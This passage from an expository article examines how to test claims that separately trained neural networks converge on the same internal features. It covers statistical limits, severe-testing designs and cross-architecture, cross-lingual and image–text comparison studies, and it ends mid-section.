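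A similar method could work for networks that descend from one another by copied weights. With a record of which model came from which, researchers could estimate how often further training adds or removes a feature, and whether two features tend to appear together. But networks trained separately from random weights have no common ancestor. They resemble one another because of shared data and design, which is more like neighbouring languages borrowing from each other, and Jäger's trees do not include borrowing. A tree of models would correct for several models descending from Llama 2, but not for unrelated developers using the same web archive.

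### How many networks could still lack the feature?

When every model in a study has the feature, the average is 100% and there is no variation from which to calculate an error margin. The sample still limits what can be true of the population. If a share *p* of the population lacks the feature, the probability that *k* independent, randomly chosen models all have it is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest share that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

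p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Independent models that all have the feature | Share of the population that may lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If all *k* independent models in a large sample have a feature, up to about 3/*k* of the population may still lack it, at 95% confidence. This share never reaches zero, so a sample can support the claim that nearly all networks have the feature but cannot prove that all of them do. A single exception refutes the claim about all networks and weakens the claim about nearly all of them. If nine models out of ten have the feature, up to 39% of the population may lack it, at the same confidence level.

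Here *k* has to be a number of independent models. If all 30 models in the invented collection have a feature, setting *k* to 30 gives 9.5% as the share of models that may lack it. But if members of a family always inherit the feature together, there are only four independent results, and the share is 53%. Effective numbers such as 3.7 are only rough guides in this formula, because they describe the precision of an average rather than the chance that every model agrees. The number of separate lineages is easier to justify, provided that the lineages share nothing else that could produce the feature.

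The limit is tighter when the population is small. Suppose researchers examine 20 of 40 lineages of released models, chosen at random, and find the feature in all 20. The formula, which assumes an unlimited population, gives a limit of 14%. An exact count shows that at most 4 of the 40 lineages, or 10%, could plausibly lack the feature.

The formula also assumes that the models are a random sample of the population that the claim is about. Reruns of one recipe can easily meet this assumption, since anyone with enough computing power can pick new seeds at random. The five reruns in which He and colleagues found a two-head circuit are such a sample, so the 45% limit applies to that recipe. For today's language models, researchers could in principle choose at random from a list, but they cannot examine the internals of the closed ones.

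Most studies use whatever models are available. Climate scientists call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity", because it contains the models that somebody had the means and motive to build. If the available models differ from other released models, 59 independent networks chosen for their availability do not support the 5% limit even for released models. Nobody has sampled the population of all networks that could be trained, so the formula gives no limit for that population, however many models agree.

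## Which comparisons would test convergence most severely?

Researchers cannot draw a random sample from all trainable networks, but they can choose which ones to compare. Some choices give a universality claim almost no chance of failing, so passing is only weak evidence for it.

### What makes a test severe

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) bases her account of evidence on this idea. She sets two conditions for data to count in favour of a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have been very unlikely to pass the test so well if it were false. The word "severity" comes from Karl Popper, who linked it to how stringently a test probes whether a claim is false. In Mayo's version, severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

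Data can agree with a claim without testing it severely. In 1919, astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight during an eclipse, and the result fitted Einstein's law of gravity. But several other theories predict the same law, so Mayo (2021) accepts that the eclipse could not test Einstein's theory against them. Similarly, a feature that occurs in two transformers with the same tokenizer could reflect either convergence or an effect of the tokenizer.

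Severity also depends on how researchers choose what to report. Suppose that none of ten features is universal, but each has a 10% chance of matching between two models anyway. If the researchers test all ten, they have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one "universal" feature. They can avoid this by choosing the feature, the layer and the threshold for a match before they look at the results. Another remedy, which Gurnee and colleagues used in their study of neurons, is to repeat the whole search on a control with scrambled neurons.

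### The tokenizer example in numbers

Suppose researchers have found a feature in one language model and think it equally likely that the feature reflects the structure of text or comes from the tokenizer. If it reflects the structure of text, a second model will have it with probability 0.8, whatever its tokenizer. If it comes from the tokenizer, the second model will have it with probability 0.8 if it uses the same tokenizer and 0.1 if it uses a different one. Testing a model with the same tokenizer therefore leaves the probability of the text explanation at 0.5, whether or not the feature appears. Testing a model with a different tokenizer raises that probability to about 0.89 if the feature appears and lowers it to about 0.18 if it doesn't.

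| Second model's tokenizer | Second model has the feature | Second model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 50% | 50% |
| Different | 89% | 18% |

The 89% is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), and the 18% is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9). When the models share a tokenizer, both explanations predict the same thing, so neither result favors one over the other, and testing more features or more text would not help. In Mayo's terms, if the tokenizer is the real cause, the text explanation has a 20% chance of failing the comparison with a shared tokenizer and a 90% chance of failing the one with different tokenizers.

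Mayo would not accept the 89% as a measure of severity, because it compares only two explanations. She criticises an example by van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers that compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. One white swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the evidence favours the first by an infinite ratio. But observing one white swan barely tests whether the figure is 90% rather than 30% or 60%.

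Mayo's opponents want to keep likelihood ratios and make tests stringent by comparing sharply different hypotheses. This works in the narrow case where researchers fix two precise hypotheses in advance and one of them is true. The probability that the evidence favours the wrong one by a factor of *c* or more is then at most 1/*c*. In the example, a match favours the text explanation by a factor of 8 and occurs one time in ten when the tokenizer is the cause.

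The guarantee no longer holds if there is a third explanation. Suppose both models trained on the same web crawl, and the feature comes from pages that the crawl repeats. Two models with different tokenizers would still have an 80% chance of matching, so the text explanation would have only a 20% chance of failing the test even though it is false. The comparison is a severe test of whether the tokenizer is responsible, but a weak test of whether the feature reflects the structure of text.

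### Changing everything or changing one thing

Researchers can test several rival explanations by comparing models that differ in everything or models that differ in one ingredient at a time. To compare these designs, suppose that the structure of text, the tokenizer, the architecture and the web crawl are four possible explanations for a feature, each with a prior probability of 25%. As before, under each explanation, the probability of a match is 0.8 if the supposed cause is still present in the second model and 0.1 if it is not.

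| Comparison and result | Structure of text | Tokenizer | Architecture | Web crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tokenizer differs; match | 32% | 4% | 32% | 32% |
| Only the tokenizer differs; no match | 13% | 60% | 13% | 13% |
| All three ingredients differ; match | 73% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| All three ingredients differ; no match | 7% | 31% | 31% | 31% |

When all three ingredients differ, a match counts against three rival explanations at once. A mismatch shows that at least one of the ingredients probably matters, but not which one. When only the tokenizer differs, a mismatch points to the tokenizer, but a match barely supports the text explanation, since the shared architecture or crawl could still be responsible.

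Three separate comparisons, each changing one ingredient, can together provide as strong a test as the wide comparison. If all three produce a match, the probability of the text explanation again reaches 73%, provided that the comparisons are independent of each other once the explanation is fixed. This takes four models instead of two, but if one comparison fails, the researchers know which ingredient to investigate.

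Schupbach found this logic in the experiments on Brownian motion. Harris sets out Schupbach's formal conditions for a new result to add support. The claim and some rival must both explain all the results so far, and the claim must predict the new result while the rival predicts its absence. Once researchers have found a feature in several architectures, a tenth architecture therefore adds little support, much less than the first model with a different tokenizer.

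John Stuart Mill described both designs in the nineteenth century. In his method of agreement, an investigator collects cases of a phenomenon that share only one circumstance and concludes that this circumstance is connected with the phenomenon's cause. In his method of difference, the investigator compares a case where the phenomenon occurs with one where it doesn't. If the cases differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of it.

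Mill recognised that the method of agreement is weak because a phenomenon can have more than one cause. Fu and colleagues found an example in number embeddings. Networks can learn to make a number's remainders readable either from the way numbers occur in ordinary text or from addition problems whose numbers span several tokens. Someone who compared a network trained on text with one trained on addition would find the same feature in both, but would be wrong to attribute the feature to whatever the two kinds of training have in common.

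The method of difference needs two cases that differ in only one respect. That is hard to arrange with networks, since a new architecture usually needs a new learning rate, and a new tokenizer changes how often each token occurs. Results also vary by chance between runs. Suppose a feature appears in half of all training runs, whatever the tokenizer. If researchers trained one model with each of two tokenizers, the feature would appear in only one of the two models half of the time, and the researchers would wrongly blame the tokenizer.

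### Crossing the ingredients

A factorial design trains a model for each combination of ingredients, so the same models provide both wide and narrow comparisons. Two tokenizers, two architectures and two datasets give eight recipes, which form 28 pairs. Of these, 12 differ in one ingredient, 12 in two and 4 in all three.

Each ingredient is also tested four times. For example, four pairs of models differ only in their tokenizer, one pair for each combination of architecture and data. If the tokenizer made no difference, the chance that the feature would appear in all four models with one tokenizer and in none with the other would be at most 1 in 128. Changing one ingredient at a time from a single starting recipe would give only one such pair per ingredient, and the two models could disagree by chance up to half of the time.

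The design also shows whether the effect of one ingredient depends on another. Fu and colleagues, for example, found that the best architecture changed with the optimizer. To distinguish this kind of dependence from chance, researchers should train each recipe with several seeds. Three seeds for each of the eight recipes make 24 runs.

The number of recipes doubles with every ingredient, so seven ingredients would need 128. Researchers can save money by training only some of the recipes. With three ingredients (architecture, data and tokenizer), they could train a starting recipe and the three recipes that differ from it in exactly two ingredients. Each version of each ingredient then appears twice. But in these four recipes the tokenizer changes exactly when just one of the other two ingredients changes, so the researchers could not tell an effect of the tokenizer from a joint effect of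 architecture and data.

Even the full design cannot test whether convergence depends on the ingredients it holds constant, such as English text and next-token prediction if all 24 networks share them.

### Eight comparisons

The table lists comparisons roughly from narrowest to widest. The costs are rough estimates and assume models small enough for a research group to train.

| Comparison | Rival explanation it removes | What the systems still share | What a failure to match would mean | Rough cost |
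|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | An accident of one set of starting weights | The whole recipe | The recipe does not determine the feature | One run per seed, or nothing where seeds are public |
| Disjoint data, same language | Accidents of particular documents | Language, tokenizer, design and often the types of source | The feature depends on particular texts or sources | One run, plus removing duplicates across the split |
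| Different tokenizer | The way the text is cut into tokens | Data, architecture, objective, numerals | The feature depends on the cuts, or on how often each token occurs | One run, plus lining up test inputs that have different tokens |
| Different architecture | One design's way of processing text | Data, tokenizer, objective and often residual connections | Some part of the design matters | One run, plus tuning the new design |
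| Different objective | The demands of predicting the next token | Data, tokenizer and most of the architecture | The feature serves one objective, or depends on something that changed with it | One run, plus adapting the design |
| Different language | Accidents of English grammar and of the English web | Common human concerns, translated pages, often numerals and names | The feature belongs to one language, or the translated test sentences differ in some other way | A dataset and usually a tokenizer for each language, plus translated test sentences |
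| Different modality, such as text and images | Anything specific to language or text files | People's choice of what to write about and photograph, and often the transformer design | Unclear, because data, objective and input format all changed | No training if released models will do, plus matched pictures and captions |
| Brains | Copied weights, optimizer, training files | The physical world and the test stimuli, and for people also the culture that produced the training data | Very unclear, because the recordings are also noisy and coarse | No training, but expensive recordings unless published ones will do |

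A comparison rules out its rival explanation only if the researchers carry it out carefully. If they create disjoint datasets by splitting one web crawl at random, both will contain documents from the same websites, and possibly copies of the same page. Splitting by source, for example into news and fiction, rules out more rival explanations but makes a mismatch harder to interpret. Similarly, a model trained to fill in missing words usually uses context from both directions, so it differs from a next-token predictor in more than its objective.

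Which rows matter depends on the population the claim is about. Comparing models trained with different seeds and on disjoint English data is a fair test of the claim that transformers learn a certain circuit from English text. Testing the claim that any system that learns about the world will have a certain feature requires the comparisons in the lower half of the table.

It makes sense to start at the top of the table, with models that differ only in random seed, because these comparisons are easy to run and a mismatch already counts heavily against a claim of universality. Trott similarly reasons that if findings don't carry over between minimally different models, they are unlikely to carry over to models that differ more.

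### What new training runs would cost

Testing for convergence this way means training new models, which takes a lot of computation. The amount depends mainly on the models' size. In their controlled experiments, Fu and colleagues trained networks with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens each. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token by a common rule of thumb, so one such run needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that sustains 300 trillion operations per second would finish one run in about 17 hours and all 24 runs of the factorial design in about 17 days, which is within reach of a university group.

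At the scale of Llama 2-7B, with 7 billion parameters and about 2 trillion training tokens, each run would need roughly 4,700 times as much computation. No academic group is likely to train 24 models of that size to test a single feature. Trott suggests that solving the problem fully would take large-scale coordination between institutions. In the meantime, researchers can use two public model collections, Pythia and OLMo 2.

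Small models that do a task well can refute a claim about all networks that do it well. They are less useful for supporting a claim about the largest models, because a circuit might appear only above a certain size. Fu and colleagues partly addressed this by also probing large released models, where they found some of the same features, but this does not establish that the same ingredients produce those features in the large models.

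Researchers can also start with small models and leave the expensive tests for last. If a feature disappears from a 300-million-parameter network when the tokenizer changes, they have a specific prediction to check in larger models with different tokenizers. If they started with large models from two developers, any difference they found would have dozens of possible causes.

### Matching very different models

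The more two systems differ, the harder it is to say what a match would be. Trott describes five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond. They may do the same job, sit in similar positions, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions in the space of weights or activations. All five make sense for two seeds of one transformer. But a recurrent network may have no attention heads to compare, and nobody can save checkpoints of a brain. For very different systems, sometimes we can only test whether the circuits do the same job, which Trott calls the minimal standard.

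A transformer and a brain can do the same job by different means, so agreement between them may support only the weak form of universality. Comparing such different systems can severely test whether shared causes explain the agreement, yet still use a loose standard for what counts as the same feature. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand what a match must include, and not adopt a looser standard if the systems fail the strict one.

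A matching method that often misses shared features also makes a mismatch weaker evidence. Suppose the method used on the two models with different tokenizers detects a shared feature only half of the time. The chance of finding a match is then 0.4 if the feature reflects the structure of text and 0.05 if it comes from the tokenizer. The ratio is still 8, so a match still raises the probability of the text explanation from 50% to 89%. But a mismatch now lowers it only to 39%, not to 18%, because the method may have missed the feature.

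False matches, by contrast, weaken the evidence from a match. If the method detects every shared feature but also reports a match in 30% of cases where the feature isn't shared, the chance of a reported match is 0.86 under the text explanation and 0.37 under the tokenizer explanation. A match then raises the probability of the text explanation only to 70%.

Before running the main comparison, researchers can measure how often their method misses shared features and how often it reports false matches. To measure misses, they could build pairs of models for which they know the answer, for example by adding the same invented regularity to both models' training data and confirming that both learned to use it. To measure false matches, they could add the regularity to only one model's data. These control pairs should differ as much as the models in the main comparison, because a method that works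 well between two seeds may fail between two architectures.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

The case for wide comparisons assumes that varied evidence supports a claim better than the same amount of uniform evidence. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis and dispute whether it is true.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found counterexamples to the variety-of-evidence thesis in a model where unreliable sources answer at random. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, assumed instead that an unreliable source is biased towards one answer. The thesis then held when he compared fully independent sources with fully dependent ones. It failed for some partly independent sources, but only if each was at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

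Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* extends this model in a way that fits universality research well. The extended model includes a hypothesis, consequences that the hypothesis makes more likely, and sources that report whether those consequences hold. For networks, the hypothesis could be that a feature is widespread. A consequence would be that a particular network has the feature, and a source would be the method researchers use to detect it.

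Suppose researchers have detected a feature once and want a second detection. Claveau and Grenier prove that changing the method always gives more support than repeating the first test, whether or not the network also changes. But changing only the network can give less support than examining the first network again.

In an example from Claveau and Grenier, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. A network has the feature with probability 33% if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. The method has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a 33% chance of finding the feature in every network and a 67% chance of never finding it. One detection raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%, but a second detection, in another network with the same method, lowers it to 67%. Even if the hypothesis is true, the second network probably lacks the feature, so a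 second detection gives researchers reason to suspect the method. The probability that the method finds the feature in every network rises from 39% after the first detection to 67% after the second.

This is a danger for a claim that a feature occurs in, say, a third of networks, but less so for universality claims, which predict that nearly every network has the feature. Claveau and Grenier show that the reversal requires the probabilities of the consequence under the true hypothesis and under the false one to add up to less than 100%. If a feature occurs in 90% of networks when a universality claim is true and 30% when it is false, the sum is 120%, so a second, fully separate network always adds more evidence than a second test of the first.

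Their results favour variety less when networks or methods are only partly independent. In about 28% of the combinations of values they examined, making the consequences slightly more independent did not increase the support. The combinations are not equally likely in practice, so researchers could meet this problem more or less often than that. The comparison is also flawed, because their formula for partial independence slightly changes how likely each consequence is by itself, for example from 90% to 91% halfway between the extremes. Some of the reversals may therefore come from this change rather than from variety.

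In *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, Landes (2021) raises a related objection to Claveau's earlier work. He finds that Claveau's counterexamples disappear under a measure of partial independence that avoids inconsistencies. Claveau and Grenier still recommend the thesis as a rule of thumb, because the combinations in which support increased with variety outnumbered the rest by about three to one.

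Paul Horwich also defended the thesis, arguing that varied evidence is better because it rules out more of the competing hypotheses. Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, accepts this only within a narrow domain and constructs cases where it fails. In one of them, a simple hypothesis and three more complicated ones predict the value of a measurement. The evidence is that the value lies either between 0 and 0.1 or between about 0.86 and 1, and the second range counts as the more varied evidence because it is wider.

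Under the simple hypothesis, both ranges have a probability of about 6.6%. Under one of its rivals, the wider range has a probability of 6.1%, but the narrow range has only 0.3%. The less varied evidence therefore supports the simple hypothesis over this rival far more strongly than the more varied evidence does.

*On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* (Landes and Destercke, 2025) extends the debate to people who express their beliefs as ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. The thesis then splits into two claims, that varied evidence gives more support and that it reduces uncertainty more. Both claims fail in some cases, and Landes and Destercke report that nobody could predict which cases without working through the mathematics.

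Landes's measurement example can guide the choice of models in universality research. If a shared tokenizer is the main rival explanation for convergence, comparing two transformers with different tokenizers is a more severe test than comparing ten architectures trained with one tokenizer, even though the ten look more varied. Only the first comparison could show that the convergence doesn't depend on a shared tokenizer.

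## What have comparisons between very different models found?

Researchers have compared language models that differ in architecture or in the human language they learned, and have compared text models with image models. In nearly all of these comparisons, the networks agreed much more than unrelated networks would. But they still had things in common that could explain part of the agreement.

### A transformer and Mamba

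Mamba is a language model architecture without attention heads. It reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a state that it updates with each token. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with the transformer Pythia-160M. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models and ran a million tokens of web text through them. Then, for each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with its own.

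The best matches correlated at 0.74 on average. To see how well features match when less has changed, the researchers repeated the search with a Pythia-160M trained from a different seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original model.

| Source of the second set of features | What differs from the first set | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | SAE training only | 0.81 |
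| Another Pythia seed | SAE training, starting weights, data order | 0.76 |
| Mamba | All of these and the architecture | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture as well as the seed lowered the average by only 0.02. Most of the gap between the average and 1 appears even when both sets of features come from one network, so the SAEs cause that part of the gap. The 0.02 is probably an underestimate, because the Mamba model has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Each search in Mamba therefore had twice as many candidates, and the best of more candidates is usually a slightly better match.

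Pythia and Mamba learned from the same corpus, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but the features that matched almost perfectly were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. A model with another tokenizer might not have those tokens. Features that respond to a wider theme usually matched with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that two features can respond to the same theme but differ in how strongly they respond to each example. That is plausible, but a correlation of 0.5 does not show whether the features share a theme.

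Mamba's induction circuit is also organised much like a transformer's, except that it often stores information about a token in its state one position after that token. This fits the weak form of universality, in which networks share a principle but implement it differently.

Later work has found limits to agreement across architectures. Fu and colleagues found that an LSTM did not make the last digit of a number readable, unlike three newer designs trained on the same text. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze. These predictors had the same architecture and objective, but each received its input from a different image model, whose weights stayed fixed. During training, predictors that used a vision transformer mostly became more alike, even though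 the vision transformers had learned from different objectives. The predictor that used a ResNet did not become more like them.

The ResNet predictor was also much worse at some of the tasks. When pushing an object into place, it succeeded in 26% of attempts, compared with 68% to 90% for the others. Its failure to converge is evidence against the claim that all networks trained on a task converge, but weaker evidence against the claim that networks that do the task well converge.

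### The same task in English and Chinese

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a distilled version of the Chinese-language model CPM that has the same architecture and number of parameters. It tested both models on indirect-object identification, the task on which He and colleagues later compared circuit sizes.

The researchers traced which attention heads affected the answer and found similar circuits in both models. Some heads detected the repeated name, others kept attention away from it, and a third group copied the remaining name into the answer. The one difference was that GPT-2 had heads that lowered the probability of the names the copying heads promoted, whereas the Chinese model had heads that suppressed the repeated name directly.

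The two models were trained on different languages and have no reported shared lineage, so copied weights are unlikely to explain their similarity, though their identical architecture might. The evidence also comes from only one task, on which the Chinese model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 84.5% of cases, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2.

The circuits in the English and Chinese models use similar kinds of heads to carry out similar steps, but they may not use a similar number of heads. The number of heads needed for the task can differ even between English models.

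### Language models that each learned one language

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of comparison from one pair of models to 36 pairs. The models come from Goldfish, a family of small models that each learned from text in a single language. The main experiment uses nine of them, trained on English, French, Spanish, German, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. All nine have the same architecture and 125 million parameters, but each has its own vocabulary. Each learned from about 1,000 megabytes of text.

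The researchers gave two models translations of the same sentences and compared the final layers with CKA. The average over the 36 pairs was 0.78. When they shuffled the sentences of one language so that none was matched with its translation, the average fell to 0.17. This control is important because CKA can be high for unrelated networks when there are few inputs.

The gap was about as large on three other collections of translations. It was smaller for individual words, where translated words scored 0.38 and shuffled ones 0.03. For one way of averaging over the words in a sentence, the paper's summary gives a mean of 0.72, but its detailed results for the 36 pairs are all at least 0.73 and average 0.79. The shuffled scores are also higher in the detailed results, so the gap is still about 0.56.

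Zhou and colleagues conclude that neither the shared architecture nor surface statistics can explain the gap, since the shuffled control uses the same sentences. But a sentence and its translation usually have similar lengths and contain the same numerals and names, and shuffling removes these matches along with the match in meaning. Pairing each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length would be a stricter control.

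#### Closer languages agree more

Models agreed less when the grammars of their languages were more different. Agreement was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Across the 36 pairs, CKA had a rank correlation of −0.64 with syntactic distance, taken from a database of linguistic features. Models that predicted text better also agreed more, though this relationship was weaker (a correlation of −0.43 with the pair's average error).

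The correlation suggests that part of the agreement comes from what particular languages have in common, because grammar should not matter if the models agreed only because every language describes the same world. Syntactic distance is not the only possible cause. Languages with similar grammars often belong to one family and are spoken in neighbouring regions, and Zhou and colleagues did not try to separate these effects. Shared writing may also matter. The Chinese model was most similar to the Japanese one (0.82), and the two languages share many written characters, although Japanese puts the verb last and Chinese does not.

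The 36 pairs also come from only nine models, each appearing in eight pairs, so the correlation is less certain than its p-value of under 0.001 implies.

More training text made the models more alike. In a repeat of the comparison with Goldfish models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes of text, the average CKA rose at every step. The models trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes also have more parameters than those trained on 5 and 10, so some of the increase between 10 and 100 megabytes may come from model size.

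#### Do the larger models share only their objective?

Similarity within Goldfish could come from the family's shared design. To check this, Zhou and colleagues compared five models of roughly a billion parameters from different research groups. Translated sentences scored 0.71 on average and shuffled ones 0.18, and all ten model pairs scored above their controls. The researchers describe the models as "sharing nothing but the objective of modelling text", but the models' specifications don't support that.

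| Model | Language | Design | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | English | GPT-NeoX | 24 | 2,048 |
| Zh-Pythia-1.4B | Chinese | GPT-NeoX | 24 | 2,048 |
| Tucano-1B | Portuguese | LLaMA | 22 | 2,048 |
| Bielik-1.5B | Polish | Qwen2.5 | 28 | 1,536 |
| Minerva-1B | Italian | Mistral | 16 | 2,048 |

The English and Chinese models have the same design, down to the number of layers and attention heads, and all five models are transformers. The Polish model's technical report, *Bielik v3 Small* (2025), describes adapting it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 by adding layers and replacing the tokenizer with a Polish one. Qwen2.5 was trained on many languages, so Bielik's training was not limited to Polish.

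Neither problem seems to have raised the average. The four pairs that include the Polish model had the lowest scores, from 0.61 to 0.67, and the other six averaged 0.76. How similar the languages are appears to matter more here than the models' design. The English and Chinese models scored 0.70 with the same design, while the English and Portuguese models scored 0.84 with different designs.

Zhou and colleagues compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, which has the same width and number of layers but a different tokenizer and training text. CKA was above the shuffled control at every layer but dipped in the middle ones. CKA between Goldfish models of different languages stayed about level across the layers. Middle layers may therefore be more alike in networks trained with the same recipe, even if their languages differ.

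#### How much English was in the other corpora?

A training corpus meant to contain only Hindi may still include some English, because web text often mixes languages. Earlier research found that small amounts of foreign text can give a model abilities in another language. Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 lines from each Goldfish corpus and used a program to identify the language of each line. In the eight non-English corpora of the main experiment, at most 0.1% of the lines were English. At that rate, a 1,000-megabyte corpus would contain about 1 megabyte of English, which is less text than the smallest Goldfish models were trained on.

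This makes English text an unlikely explanation for the main result. The audit labels whole lines, though, so it would miss English names and phrases within a Hindi sentence, and it can't detect text translated from English, which would give several languages the same content. The researchers also paired the English model with models of four languages that have less text available. The corpora for those languages were noisier, and 1.54% of the Swahili lines were English.

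### One rotation between two languages

CKA shows that two networks arrange sentences similarly, but not how to convert one network's activations into the other's. Zhou and colleagues looked for a single rotation that does this for each pair of Goldfish models. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two models, with one row for each translated sentence. The rotation W minimises

‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I,

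where I is the identity matrix. The condition on W allows only rotations and reflections. The best W has an exact solution: decompose XᵀY into UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and set W = UVᵀ.

A rotation in 768 dimensions can fit some data well by accident, so the researchers fitted it on 80% of about 5,000 translated sentences and tested it on the rest. For each test sentence, they rotated the first model's activations and checked whether the closest sentence in the second language was the translation. This was true in 88.7% of cases, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Maps that could also stretch or bend the space came closer to the target activations on average but found the translation less often, in about 81% of cases. The rotation's success rate fell to 77.5% when the researchers added the sentences used for fitting as extra wrong answers.

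The right sentence can be found among about a thousand without a close match between the two models' activations. At the eighth layer, the error left after rotation was 0.79 to 0.93 times as large as the second model's activations for the four language pairs examined, or 62% to 86% as large in squared terms. More than two-thirds of the squared error lay outside the 50 directions in which the second model's activations vary most, and Zhou and colleagues argue that error there may have little effect on what the model does. The two models are therefore rotated copies of each other only along their main directions.

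### Steering one model with another's activations

If the error doesn't matter, the second model should be able to use the rotated activations. Zhou and colleagues tested this on facts about capital cities:

1. The English model reads "The capital of France is", and the researchers record its activations at the word for the country.
2. They apply the rotations they fitted earlier on whole sentences.
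3. The German model reads the same kind of prompt about another country, such as Japan.
4. The researchers replace the German model's activations at the country's name with the rotated English ones, from a chosen layer onwards.
5. They check whether the German model now gives a higher probability to "Paris".

The probability rose in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on which of five languages the second model had learned. The researchers estimated a ceiling by inserting the second model's own activations for France, which raised the probability in 76% to 98% of cases. Random activations with the same average and spread raised it about half the time, and English activations without the rotation raised it less than half the time.

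This is stronger evidence than similarity scores, because the second model had to use the information it received. The rotation also worked on a new kind of sentence and at a new position in the text without refitting. For six other kinds of fact, such as which city a landmark is in, the rotated activations again did better than random ones between English and German.

However, the reported success rates are easy to overinterpret. According to the paper's summary, the German model's prediction flips to the English model's answer, but the experiment counts any rise in the probability of "Paris" as a success, even if the German model still prefers "Tokyo". For each language, the researchers also started the replacement at whichever layer worked best. For German, the success rate was 85% with that layer and 79.7% with a layer fixed in advance. The 870 cases for each language come from pairing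 only 30 countries in every possible way, so the effective sample is much smaller.

Zhou and colleagues ran the rotation and steering tests only within Goldfish, so the models' shared architecture is still a possible explanation for the results. Nobody has yet repeated the tests on the five models from different groups.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued much more broadly that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They think the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are imperfect reflections of an ideal reality.

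"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three pressures that would make the representations of different models converge. A network that has to solve more tasks has fewer representations to choose from, because each task rules some out. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen with size.

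These pressures lead to a single representation only if the tasks and the preference for simplicity rule out all others. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes a case where the task allows more than one. Many networks produce their output by multiplying their last internal representation by a matrix. If we stretch the representation in one direction and change the matrix to compensate, every output stays the same, so both versions fit any data equally well.

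The researchers tested this on small linear networks that learned to reproduce their own inputs. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on the distances between inputs, at any training set size tested. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably once they had at least 4,096 training examples. Results for larger image networks were mixed, and several of the researchers' predictions failed. Still, two models could agree on distances partly because their developers both used weight decay.

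#### Measuring images against captions

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used images with captions. For each image, they found the ten images that the vision model placed closest to it. For its caption, they found the ten captions that the language model placed closest. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

overlap = average of |N(image) ∩ N(caption)| / 10,

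where N stands for the set of ten nearest neighbours. With 1,024 image–caption pairs, two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours (10 out of 1,023). The score rose as the language models became more capable, and the researchers took this as evidence of convergence.

Comparing vision models with language models removes most of what language models have in common with each other, but several links remain. Of the five groups of vision models, one, CLIP, was trained on images with captions, and a second consists of CLIP models with further training. A third was trained on categories that people had assigned to images. The other two, MAE and DINOv2, were trained without labels, so they provide the cleanest comparisons. All the vision and language models are transformers. The comparison uses images and captions from Wikipedia, which many language models were trained on, so they may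 have already seen some of the captions.

### Does the trend survive a correction for chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike simply because they are larger, for two reasons. Wider models have more dimensions, which raises the CKA that chance alone would produce. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, which tends to rise with the number of pairs even if every score is due to chance.

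Their correction estimates how high the score would be by chance. They shuffle the captions 200 times, recalculate the best score over all pairs of layers each time, and take a threshold that only 5% of the scores exceed. The corrected score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the original score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, for example, becomes 0.125.

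Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image–caption pairs as in the original study. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only distances between nearby points showed no agreement after the correction. The researchers conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

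#### The reply

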